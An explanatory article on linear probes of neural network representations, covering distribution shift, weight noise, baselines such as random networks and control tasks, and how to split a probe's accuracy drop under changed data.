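# Linear probes under distribution shift and weight noise: what they show about a model's generalisation

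## What a linear probe is, and what it means to change the test data or the weights

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor fitted to the internal activations of a trained neural network, without changing the network. If the probe predicts a label well, the activations contain that label in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what each layer of a network computes. Probes also help to locate the fault when a network's accuracy has dropped, either because the test data no longer resemble the training data or because someone has added random noise to the network's weights.

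### Representation and readout

For example, a small network that classifies handwritten digits might take as input a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, producing one map per filter. The network sets the negative values to zero, shrinks the maps, and repeats these steps with more filters. A fully connected layer then turns the final maps into a list of, say, 512 numbers. That list is the network's representation of the image at that layer (each earlier layer has its own). The final layer multiplies the 512 numbers by a table of weights with ten rows, one per digit, and adds a constant to each result to get a score for each digit. The network predicts the digit with the highest score.

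Write r(x) for the representation of input x just before the final layer. The network's class scores are then

network scores = U r(x) + c

and U and c together form the readout, or head. Everything up to r(x) is nonlinear; the readout is linear. Standard language models have the same shape: as Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, set out, a transformer scores the possible next tokens with a linear map of its last representation.

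Because 512 numbers go in and ten come out, many different representations produce identical scores. This means r(x) can contain information that never reaches the output. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes this argument but cautions that the discarded information is not guaranteed to be useful for the task.

### The probe and its scores

A probe has the same form as the readout, with weights of its own:

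probe scores = W r(x) + b

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network, stores each input's representation r(x), and chooses W and b so that the scores match the labels. The representations can come from any layer. The labels can be the network's own classes or something the network never had to output.

For class labels the usual method is logistic regression. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities (exponentiate each score, divide by the sum), and the fit minimises

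loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of example i, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. For a numerical target, ridge regression minimises the squared error with the same penalty:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − W r(xᵢ) − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

Both problems are convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two people who fit the same probe to the same data with the same λ should get practically the same answer.

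Accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier gets right, is the usual score for a classification probe. For regression the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of the test targets. Suppose the targets are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the denominator is 5. A probe that misses each target by 0.5 has a total squared error of 1 and an R² of 0.8. A probe that gets the spacing exactly right but predicts 2 too high every time has a total squared error of 16 and an R² of −2.2. So a constant offset, which is a common effect of changed data, can push R² far below zero even when the predictions are perfectly correlated with the targets. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly negative values for a robot-control model. On one set of features, probes trained to predict an object's position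 in familiar scenes had a median R² of −3.33 in altered scenes.

R² also depends on how spread out the test targets are. If the four targets above had half the spread and the errors stayed at 0.5, R² would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, although the probe would be just as precise. Anyone comparing R² across two datasets should also look at the raw errors.

A low probe score means that the information is not *linearly* available, though it may still be present. Saurez, Lee and Har trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear head in place of the usual linear one. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached about 20%. Using only linear probes is easiest to justify at the last layer of an ordinary classifier, where the network's own readout is also linear and so has the same expressive power as the probe.

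### Where probing came from

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They wanted to monitor every layer of a network during and after training, and they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points. No layer can add information about the label that the layer before it lacked, yet deeper layers are more useful for classification. Alain and Bengio explained this by arguing that the layers change the form of the information so that a linear classifier can use it at the end.

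Their measurements fit that account. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, a probe on the raw input had an error of 99%. The error was 51% after the thirteenth of the network's sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, even though training directly pushes only the final layer towards linear separability.

They also used probes to find a defect. They built a digit classifier with 128 layers and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained and its loss looked fine, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. This is the closest precedent for using probes under shift and noise, because a linear fit that takes little compute revealed a problem inside the network that couldn't be seen from the output alone. However, a high probe score doesn't by itself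 show that a layer learned anything in training. On the digit data, the layers of an untrained network reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

### Ways for the test data to change

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to fit a model or probe and the data used to test it. Test data from the same distribution as the fitting data are in-distribution (ID); test data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), so a shift can change the input distribution P(x), the rule P(y | x) that connects inputs to labels, or both.

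**Changed image quality.** The inputs change but the correct labels stay the same, which is what "covariate shift" usually means. For example, a photograph of a goldfinch keeps its label when fog is added. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies fifteen kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives comparison figures for a standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy drops from 76.0% on the clean images to 39.8% on the corrupted ones.

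In subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of land use in satellite images that was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. (The test images also come from later years than the training images, so this isn't purely subpopulation shift.) If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, average accuracy would be about 53%. With equal shares it would be about 44%, nine points lower, even though the classifier's accuracy on each continent would be the same.

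**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label, P(y | x). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that revises its treatment protocols, after which patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes. A readout fitted to the old outcomes will be wrong however good the representation is. According to the paper, a change in P(y | x) can also come from an unrecorded factor or from how patients came to be included in the data, and each cause needs its own remedy.

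The test data may include **new classes**, meaning categories missing from training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift. The readout has no row of weights for a new class, so the network's accuracy on that class is necessarily zero and therefore uninformative. Kirichenko and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they moved an ImageNet network to a dataset with nine coarser categories. The old final layer didn't fit those categories, so they had to train a new one before they could measure a baseline.

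The names for different kinds of shift are not settled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies the arrival of a new class as "label shift", a term that *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reserves for shifts such as a change in how common each class is. Real shifts also combine several kinds. Checking which of P(x) and P(y | x) changed is safer than relying on the name.

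### Adding noise to the weights

Weight noise leaves the data alone and disturbs the network. Someone takes the trained parameters, adds random numbers to them, and tests the result with no further training. In the absolute version every parameter θⱼ gets noise of the same size:

θⱼ′ = θⱼ + σ εⱼ

where the εⱼ are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the relative version the noise grows with the weight:

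θⱼ′ = θⱼ + σ |θⱼ| εⱼ

A common variant replaces |θⱼ| with the typical size of the weights in that layer, so that weights near zero receive noise too.

Absolute noise with σ = 0.01 is half the size of a typical weight in a layer whose weights are around 0.02, but a fiftieth of the size in a layer whose weights are around 0.5. If a network only sets negative values to zero between layers, multiplying one layer's weights and constants by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves its outputs unchanged for every input. Absolute noise of a given σ will still damage the two versions differently. Relative noise scales with the weights, so it affects both versions equally.

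Absolute noise in the readout weights U adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ‖r(x)‖ to each class score, where ‖r(x)‖ is the length of the representation vector. If σ = 0.01 and the length is 20, the standard deviation of the error is 0.2 for each score and about 0.28 for the gap between two scores. Inputs whose top two scores were further apart than that will mostly keep their prediction. There is no such simple formula for noise in earlier layers, because it passes through every nonlinear step that follows.

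### Network and probe, before and after

Comparing accuracy before and after a change can show that something broke, but not what broke. For example, a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds might represent each image with two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Network A computes bird + 2 × background and answers "waterbird" when the total is positive. Network B uses the same formula but has lost the information about the bird, so its first number is always 0. The background determines the answer in both networks, so they agree on every image. If bird and background match in 95% of the training images, both networks score 95% on those images overall and 0% on the mismatched ones. But on data where every combination is equally common, a new readout would reach 100% on A's representations and 50%, the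 level of guessing, on B's.

Studies in this area therefore compare the accuracy of the network with the accuracy of a probe, each measured before and after the test data or the weights change. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example using Waterbirds, a dataset of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In its training set, the background matches the bird in 4,555 images and doesn't match in only 240. They replaced the network's final layer with one fitted on a small set in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common.

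| | Accuracy at the training proportions | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Network with its own readout | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Same representations, new linear layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The network loses 23 points, while the refitted layer loses about one. The representation encoded the bird, but the original readout gave too much weight to the background. This network started from ImageNet weights, so its bird features may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern without pretraining, in images that join an easy digit to a second, harder picture. When the easy digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group. A logistic regression on its features still classified the harder picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or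 truck.

Sometimes the problem is in the features rather than the readout. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect that ordinary training fails to learn the features that determine the label when they are noisier than the misleading ones. A new final layer can then recover little.

A third possibility is that the changed inputs contain less information about the target. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the R² of a probe for a hidden statistical quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 under shift. Either a worse representation or less informative data could explain the raw scores equally well. Weight noise avoids this ambiguity because the inputs stay the same. If the noise is only in the readout, we know in advance that a probe's accuracy will stay the same, even if the network's changes, because r(x) is unchanged.

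The meaning of a probe's "after" score depends on whether the researcher keeps the old probe (a carried-over probe) or fits a new one to data from the changed situation (a refitted probe). The new layer in the table is a refitted probe.

### Linear models that take weights as input

A linear model can also take a network's *weights* as its input and predict how accurate the network is. It looks similar on paper:

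predicted accuracy = v · φ(θ) + a

where φ(θ) is a list of numbers computed from the weights, such as the mean and variance in each layer, and v and a are the fitted coefficients. But its examples are whole networks, so fitting it takes a model zoo, a collection of trained networks with known accuracies. A thousand labelled images give an activation probe a thousand examples; a weight-based predictor needs a thousand trained networks for the same number. Its R² describes differences in accuracy between networks, and a high value is compatible with complete ignorance of what any one of them represents.

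## Fitting a probe and giving its accuracy a baseline

A linear probe takes little compute to fit, but small choices in the fitting procedure can change its score as much as the effect under study does. The score also needs a baseline, because even an untrained network can give a high probe score, as one did on Alain and Bengio's digit data.

### The fitting procedure

Start with the layer. If the question is whether a network's readout is at fault, the natural choice is the last layer. Anyone comparing several layers should choose among them on validation data, since picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. (The best layer on familiar data may also not be the best one on shifted data.)

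A probe needs one vector per input, but many networks produce several per layer. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into small patches and computes a vector for each, plus one extra vector, the CLS token, that gathers information about the whole image. A researcher can probe the CLS vector or the average of the patch vectors, and the choice affects the result. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) probed DINOv3, an image network that Meta trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Switching from the CLS vector to the patch average raised R² from 0.87 to 0.91 for the animals, which were small, and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for the people, who were larger.

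The next step is to split the labelled inputs into a training part and a test part, keeping related examples together. Each scene in this benchmark exists in two drawing styles, so Kutluozen and colleagues split by scene rather than by image. If one version of a scene were in the training part and the other in the test part, a probe could score well just by recognising the scene. The same problem arises with frames of one video, scans of one patient, or the 75 corrupted versions of each photograph in ImageNet-C.

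The researcher then chooses the penalty λ by cross-validation within the training part. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training examples into five groups, again keeping related examples together. For each candidate λ, they fit the probe on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. They keep the λ with the best average score and use it to refit the probe on the whole training part. Kutluozen and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.001 to 100,000.

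The range has to be wide because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the representation. For a single centred feature with variance v, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised coefficient by v/(v + λ). Suppose the feature determines the target exactly. If v is nine times λ, the coefficient shrinks to 0.9 of its unpenalised value and R² is 0.99. If another network holds the same information in a feature with a twentieth of that variance, the coefficient shrinks to 0.31 with the same λ, and R² is 0.52. With λ near zero, both would have an R² of about 1.

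The final baseline comes from repeating the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network, which has the same architecture but no training. The copy gets the same inputs, pooling and split, but needs its own cross-validated λ. When Kutluozen and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 1 for both networks, probes on the CLS vector had a mean R² of 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for its random copy. With cross-validation, the figures were 0.91 and 0.66. The fixed penalty shrank the untrained networks' probes much more because their features had 14 to 29 times less total variance. Cross-validation reduced the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25, so more than half of it had come from the penalty.

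Random copies also differ from one another, so it's worth making several. Kutluozen and colleagues used five for their main DINOv3 comparison and resampled the test scenes to get an interval around the difference.

### Control tasks

A random copy gives a baseline for the network, and a control task gives one for the probe by measuring how well it does on labels that it can only learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They built one for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes a language model's representation of a word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag. If "love" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. The inputs and possible tags are the same as in the real task, but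 grammar no longer helps the probe predict the right tag.

They then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising which tag goes with which word, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

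Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of constraining the probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method at the time but barely improved selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also change how representations compare. Linear probes had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, 26.0 on its first, and 20.6 on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. Their accuracies were 96.6%, 97.2% and 96.3%, so accuracy alone suggests that the second layer adds almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang attribute the second layer's higher selectivity to word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech but is harder to read from that layer, so probes there have to rely on something else.

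Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for a control task is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task doesn't much resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets the tag by prompting the language model. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

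Success on random labels can come from the representation as well as the probe. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the control task easy, as the differences between ELMo's layers suggest. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so it's safest to compare probes on the same representation.

The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the probe might be using, which need not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among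 states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position and removes any other. All 50 of the main probes had a higher area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The difference, or selectivity, averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. The control probes used the penalty chosen for the real probe, which is reasonable here because only the labels changed, whereas a random network changes the scale of the features.

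A control task can detect memorising only if the memorised items occur in both the training and the test set. If the data is split by scene or patient, memorising scenes or patients can't help the probe on the test set, so no control task is needed to check for it. Control tasks are for shortcuts that a split can't remove, such as a language's vocabulary or a scanner that supplied images to every part of the dataset.

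### Objections that baselines don't answer

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the criticisms of probing in language research. One is that a score such as 87.8% can't be judged high or low without a baseline. Besides the random network, Belinkov lists lower baselines, such as always guessing the most common label, and upper baselines, such as a model trained directly on the inputs to predict the probe's label. An upper baseline is especially useful for shifted data. If a dedicated model trained on foggy photographs can still classify them well, the fog hasn't removed the information. If it does badly, the fog may have removed the information, or the model may have had too little training data.

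Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains, but it doesn't show how accessible that information is, because it can extract even information that is hard to access. Belinkov describes a compromise that scores a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the representations, with the probe's complexity adding to that length.

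A more serious objection is that the network and the probe are trained separately, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so learning it didn't help with the task, but probes could still predict it. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted linear probes to a language model and removed the directions the probes found. Removing a property that probes could predict accurately didn't always cause a large drop in the model's own performance. But Giulianelli and colleagues improved a language model's verb agreement by using a probe for singular and plural to adjust its representations, so some probes do find information that the network uses. Telling the two cases apart requires an intervention of this sort, and can't be done with a random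 copy or a control task.

This objection is weaker when the probe predicts the network's own classes, because the network has to produce the same label. But the probe and the readout may use different features to produce that label, and a distribution shift may then affect them differently.

Belinkov also notes that probing results apply to a particular trained network and dataset. Models with different architectures have usually been trained on different data, so a difference between their probe scores may come from the data rather than the architecture. A probe also needs labels for a property chosen in advance. If a shift destroys some other property, the probe won't detect the loss.

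### Why high accuracy can come cheaply

Random networks do well for a mathematical reason. Imagine a layer with d features, each of which applies independently drawn random weights to the input. Some targets can be written as a weighted average over infinitely many such features. For these targets, which in practice include most smooth functions of the input, a linear readout of a large enough finite number of features comes as close as desired. Kutluozen and colleagues state the condition for k targets. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a readout with an expected squared error of at most ε if

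d ≥ k K² B² / (ε δ)

Here K is an upper limit on the size of each feature, and B measures how large the weights in the infinite average must be. Rougher targets have a larger B.

The proof replaces the infinite average with an average over the network's d features. Like any sample mean's, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. With two targets, K = B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a layer of 2,000 random features is enough. The proposition guarantees that a good readout exists, but finding it still requires labelled examples and a sensible penalty.

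In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the targets were the two coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned each point into an input to a two-layer network. A probe on the untrained network's representation reached an R² close to 1 once the representation was about 100 units wide. Current networks have much wider representations, although real images also vary in far more than two ways.

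The results on their drawn scenes fit the pattern. Linear probes for position had R² values of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74 on random copies of the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, whose CLS vectors have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. The trained base and large versions did much better, at 0.91 each. But a random copy of ResNet-50, with 2,048 numbers, reached 0.95, slightly above the trained version's 0.93. A probe on the raw pixels, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995. The positions were therefore almost perfectly linear in the pixels, and DINOv3 had made them slightly harder to read with a linear probe. A probe on the raw inputs takes little compute and should be reported alongside the one on the random copy.

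### How much of the representation the probed factors occupy

A probe can reach an R² near 1 on two very different kinds of representation. In the first, the probed factors account for most of the variation, and the representation is close to a linear function of them. In the second, the factors are readable but account for a tiny share of a large, curved set of features. Kutluozen and colleagues, who call the first kind a linear world model, propose three measurements to tell the two apart.

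The SVG-World benchmark consists of 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals. Each scene has an underwater drawing and a Western drawing with the same layout. The probes predict the two position coordinates of each person and animal, twelve numbers in total.

Reverse predictivity runs the regression the other way and predicts the representation from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖r(x) − V z(x) − m‖² / E‖r(x) − r̄‖²

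where z(x) lists the factors of image x, r̄ is the mean representation, V and m are the fitted coefficients, and E is the average over images. The result is the share of the representation's variance that is linear in the factors. Suppose two entries of a 100-number representation contain two factors and the other 98 contain unrelated variation of the same size. An ordinary probe recovers the factors perfectly, but R²_rev is only 2/100, or 0.02.

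R²_rev also has a ceiling below 1. A linear function of k independent factors can fill at most k dimensions, and it captures the most variance when these are the k directions in which the representation varies most (its leading principal components). If vᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, the ceiling is

C = (v₁ + … + v_k) / (v₁ + … + v_d)

Dividing R²_rev by C makes networks easier to compare.

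Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along those leading directions. The researcher keeps the first k principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and repeats the reverse regression. The score is the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains, averaged over the k components. In the remaining test, the researcher fits an ordinary probe on one drawing style and applies it to the other.

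| Measurement on SVG-World | Representation | DINOv3 | Random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of an ordinary probe, cross-validated λ | CLS vector | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | CLS vector | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling (underwater style) | CLS vector | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | CLS vector | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of predictions with true positions, same style | Patch average | 0.91 | 0.51 |
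| Correlation of predictions with true positions, other style | Patch average | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Training made a much larger difference to the reverse measurements than to the ordinary probe. Even after training, the twelve positions accounted for only about a third of the maximum possible. On this benchmark, DINOv3 is far from both a random feature map and a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues found similar shares of the maximum on celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, with 0.28 to 0.36 for trained networks and 0.07 to 0.11 for random ones.

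They regard the transfer between styles as the strongest sign of learned structure, because the gap between DINOv3 and its random copy stayed at about 0.4 although both correlations fell. But correlation ignores errors of offset and scale, and without rescaling, R² across styles was as low as −58.8. On the CLS vector, after rescaling the predictions with half of the images in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the random copies. The pattern also didn't hold for every network. For CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, the trained and random versions had similar correlations across styles (0.34 and 0.31). For ResNet-50, the random version did better, at 0.46 against 0.27.

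Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores on their measurements rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove one. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, an ordinary probe did better on DINOv3 than on its random copies (0.42 against 0.16), yet reverse predictivity was 0.09 for DINOv3 and 0.61 for the copies. When an image contains one object on a plain background, factors such as position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a random network whose representations stay close to its input can score highly without having learned anything.

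A network might score badly on both reverse predictivity and spectral concentration and still represent a factor faithfully, either along a curve or in directions with little variance. The scores can also depend on how the researcher encodes the factors, for instance whether an angle is one number or a sine and cosine. In two of six comparisons on simple benchmarks, changing the encoding reversed which network scored higher. A lower score also isn't a sign of a worse network. From the small to the large DINOv3, the ordinary probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169, perhaps because larger networks represent more things besides positions.

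A readout can use a low-variance direction well on familiar data, so these measurements don't replace the ordinary probe for locating a fault. They do help show how fragile the information is, because reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large coefficients, which also multiply any disturbance of the representation along that direction. In the simulation, two networks trained to output the coordinates both had a probe R² of 1.000, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it didn't. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that steering a network along directions that fail their tests will work on familiar data and degrade under shift, but they haven't tested this.

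### When a linear probe misses information

A probe can also fail to recover information that the representation contains. A network can store more concepts than its representation has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the representation is a weighted sum of concept directions, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the representation's entries recovers each concept. People often confuse the two, but a network can have linear representation without linear accessibility.

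A probe can fail on a new combination of concepts, as an example with a two-number representation (x, y) shows. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1). Suppose half of the training images contain A and B, which puts them at (1, 1), and the other half contain B and C, which puts them at (−1, 0). A penalised probe for A will place its boundary midway between these points, with a score proportional to 2x + y − 0.5. Images with A and C lie at (0, −1), where this score is −1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies A as absent. A probe refitted on all three pairs could classify them correctly with the rule x > −0.5.

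Refitting may not be enough when there are many concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and nonlinear decoders need when k out of m concepts are active. Nonlinear decoding needs on the order of k log(m/k), while linear decoding with a small error needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 active, the paper's figures are about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough only for the nonlinear decoder.

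These figures use 1 for the unknown constants in the formulas, so they only indicate the scale. The linear requirement is also a worst-case guarantee, since it has to hold for every possible combination of active concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work with high probability on a fixed set of active concepts, a condition Vompa considers closer to how networks operate. For the same example, again with a constant of 1, that is about 1,400 dimensions, so superposition doesn't prevent linear probes from working in networks of ordinary size.

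Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the problem in simulations where they knew the concepts and their directions. The task was to tell whether one concept's strength was above 0.5, and the test data contained combinations of concepts that were missing from training. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches separately for each input for a small set of concepts whose directions add up to the representation. It does so by minimising

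½‖r(x) − D z‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where the columns of D are the concept directions and z holds their strengths. A classifier then predicts the label from z. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached 83% accuracy on the new combinations. Sparse coding reached 92% when it had to learn the directions from data, and about 97% when it had the true directions. So the representation contained enough information, and the linear probe missed part of it. With thousands of concepts, however, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well and fell behind the linear probe.

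The difference was small on real language models. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.79% and a linear probe averaged 95.62%, but these tests used only familiar data. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so nobody has shown that this failure is common in real models under shift.

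The same architecture trained on the same task can also give opposite probe results depending on the random seed. In Saurez and colleagues' modular-division experiment, a linear probe failed where the network's nonlinear head succeeded, except in the runs where the seed led the network to arrange the numbers in a circle.

The simplest way to check a low linear probe score is to fit a small nonlinear probe, with its own control task, or a k-NN decoder, which gives an input the majority label of its nearest neighbours in representation space. If either does much better than the linear probe, the representation contains the information in a nonlinear form. At the last layer, the network's own linear readout can't use information in that form either, so refitting the readout won't recover the lost accuracy. That would require a nonlinear head or changes to earlier layers.

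## Measuring a probe on changed test data

When a network does worse on new data, testing the original probe on that data without retraining it shows whether the old direction in representation space still separates the classes. Refitting the probe on the new data then shows whether any linear direction does.

### Splitting the accuracy drop

The two tests divide the probe's loss of accuracy into two parts:

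original − carried-over = (original − refitted) + (refitted − carried-over)

"Original" is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples of the original data, and the other two terms are accuracies on held-out examples of the new data. The first bracket is the part of the drop in accuracy that remains even with new weights, and the second is the part that new weights can undo.

It's tempting to read the first bracket as damage to the representation, but it also contains any greater difficulty of the new data. The new photographs may be blurrier, the new labels may contain more mistakes, or a helpful clue may be missing. An upper baseline, here a whole network trained on the new data, provides a ceiling for estimating this share:

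original − refitted = (original − ceiling) + (ceiling − refitted)

The last bracket is closer to a measure of what the representation lacks, provided that the network had enough new data to train on.

The refitted probe needs its own cross-validated penalty and enough examples. If the original probe had 20,000 examples and the refitted one has 200, part of the first bracket comes from the smaller sample. Refitting the original probe on 200 examples of the original data shows how large that part is. With very few new labels, the refitted probe can do worse than the carried-over one, which makes the second bracket negative.

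Both probes should be scored on the same new test examples. An accuracy p measured on n independent examples has a standard error of about √(p(1−p)/n), which is two percentage points for 80% accuracy on 400 examples. On a test set of that size, a difference of a point or two between the probes is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### An example with two features

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the representation contains two features that also take these values. One, the core feature, matches the label 80% of the time in both datasets. The other, a shortcut, matches it 95% of the time in the original data and 50% in the new data. Given the label, the two features are independent.

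A probe fitted on the original data weights each feature in proportion to its log-odds of being right, which are ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4 for the core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the shortcut. Because the shortcut has the larger weight, the probe's prediction always matches the shortcut's when the two features predict different labels. The probe is therefore as accurate as the shortcut, at 95% on the original data and 50% on the new data. A probe refitted on the new data gives the shortcut a weight of zero and reaches 80%.

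| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original data | 95% |
| Carried-over probe on the new data | 50% |
| Refitted probe on the new data | 80% |
| Original minus refitted | 15 points |
| Refitted minus carried-over | 30 points |

The total drop is 45 points, and new weights recover 30 of them. The other 15 are not due to the representation, which contains both features as clearly as before. If the new inputs offer no further clues, no network could do better than 80% on them, so the representation isn't missing any information that would help.

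The choice of refitting data also affects the result. If a researcher pools old and new examples, the shortcut's match rate in the pool is a weighted average of 95% and 50%, which exceeds 80% whenever more than two thirds of the pool comes from the original data. The refitted probe then still relies on the shortcut and scores 50% on the new data, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the representation has lost the information.

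### Reading the results

The table below applies to a probe on the last layer that predicts the network's own classes. "Holds" means accuracy on the new data is close to accuracy on the original data.

| Network's own readout | Carried-over probe | Refitted probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Holds | The information is still linearly available, but the old weights no longer suit it. A new readout should recover most of the loss. |
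| Falls | Falls | Falls | The representation has lost the information or contains it in a nonlinear form, or the new inputs are harder. A nonlinear probe and a network trained on the new data help to tell these apart. |
| Falls | Holds | Holds | The readout is at fault. The probe relies on sturdier features, and it could replace the readout without any labels from the new data. |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | The probe relied on something that the readout doesn't need, so the carried-over score is a poor guide to the network. |
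| Holds | Falls | Falls | The refitted probe probably had too few examples or too strong a penalty, since a linear probe could have copied the readout. |

A probe and a readout usually rely on the same features when they are fitted to the same data, but the result in the third row can occur when they are fitted to different data. In the two-feature example, a researcher could fit the probe on a subset of the original data in which the shortcut matches the label only half the time. That probe scores 80% on both datasets, while the network's readout falls from 95% to 50%.

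A refitted probe is trained on new labels that were not used to train the network, so its accuracy shows only what is available in the representation. The probe would score just as well if the network's own readout gave the core feature zero weight. A high refitted score is therefore useful to someone who plans to replace the readout, but it doesn't show that the network is reliable with its current readout.

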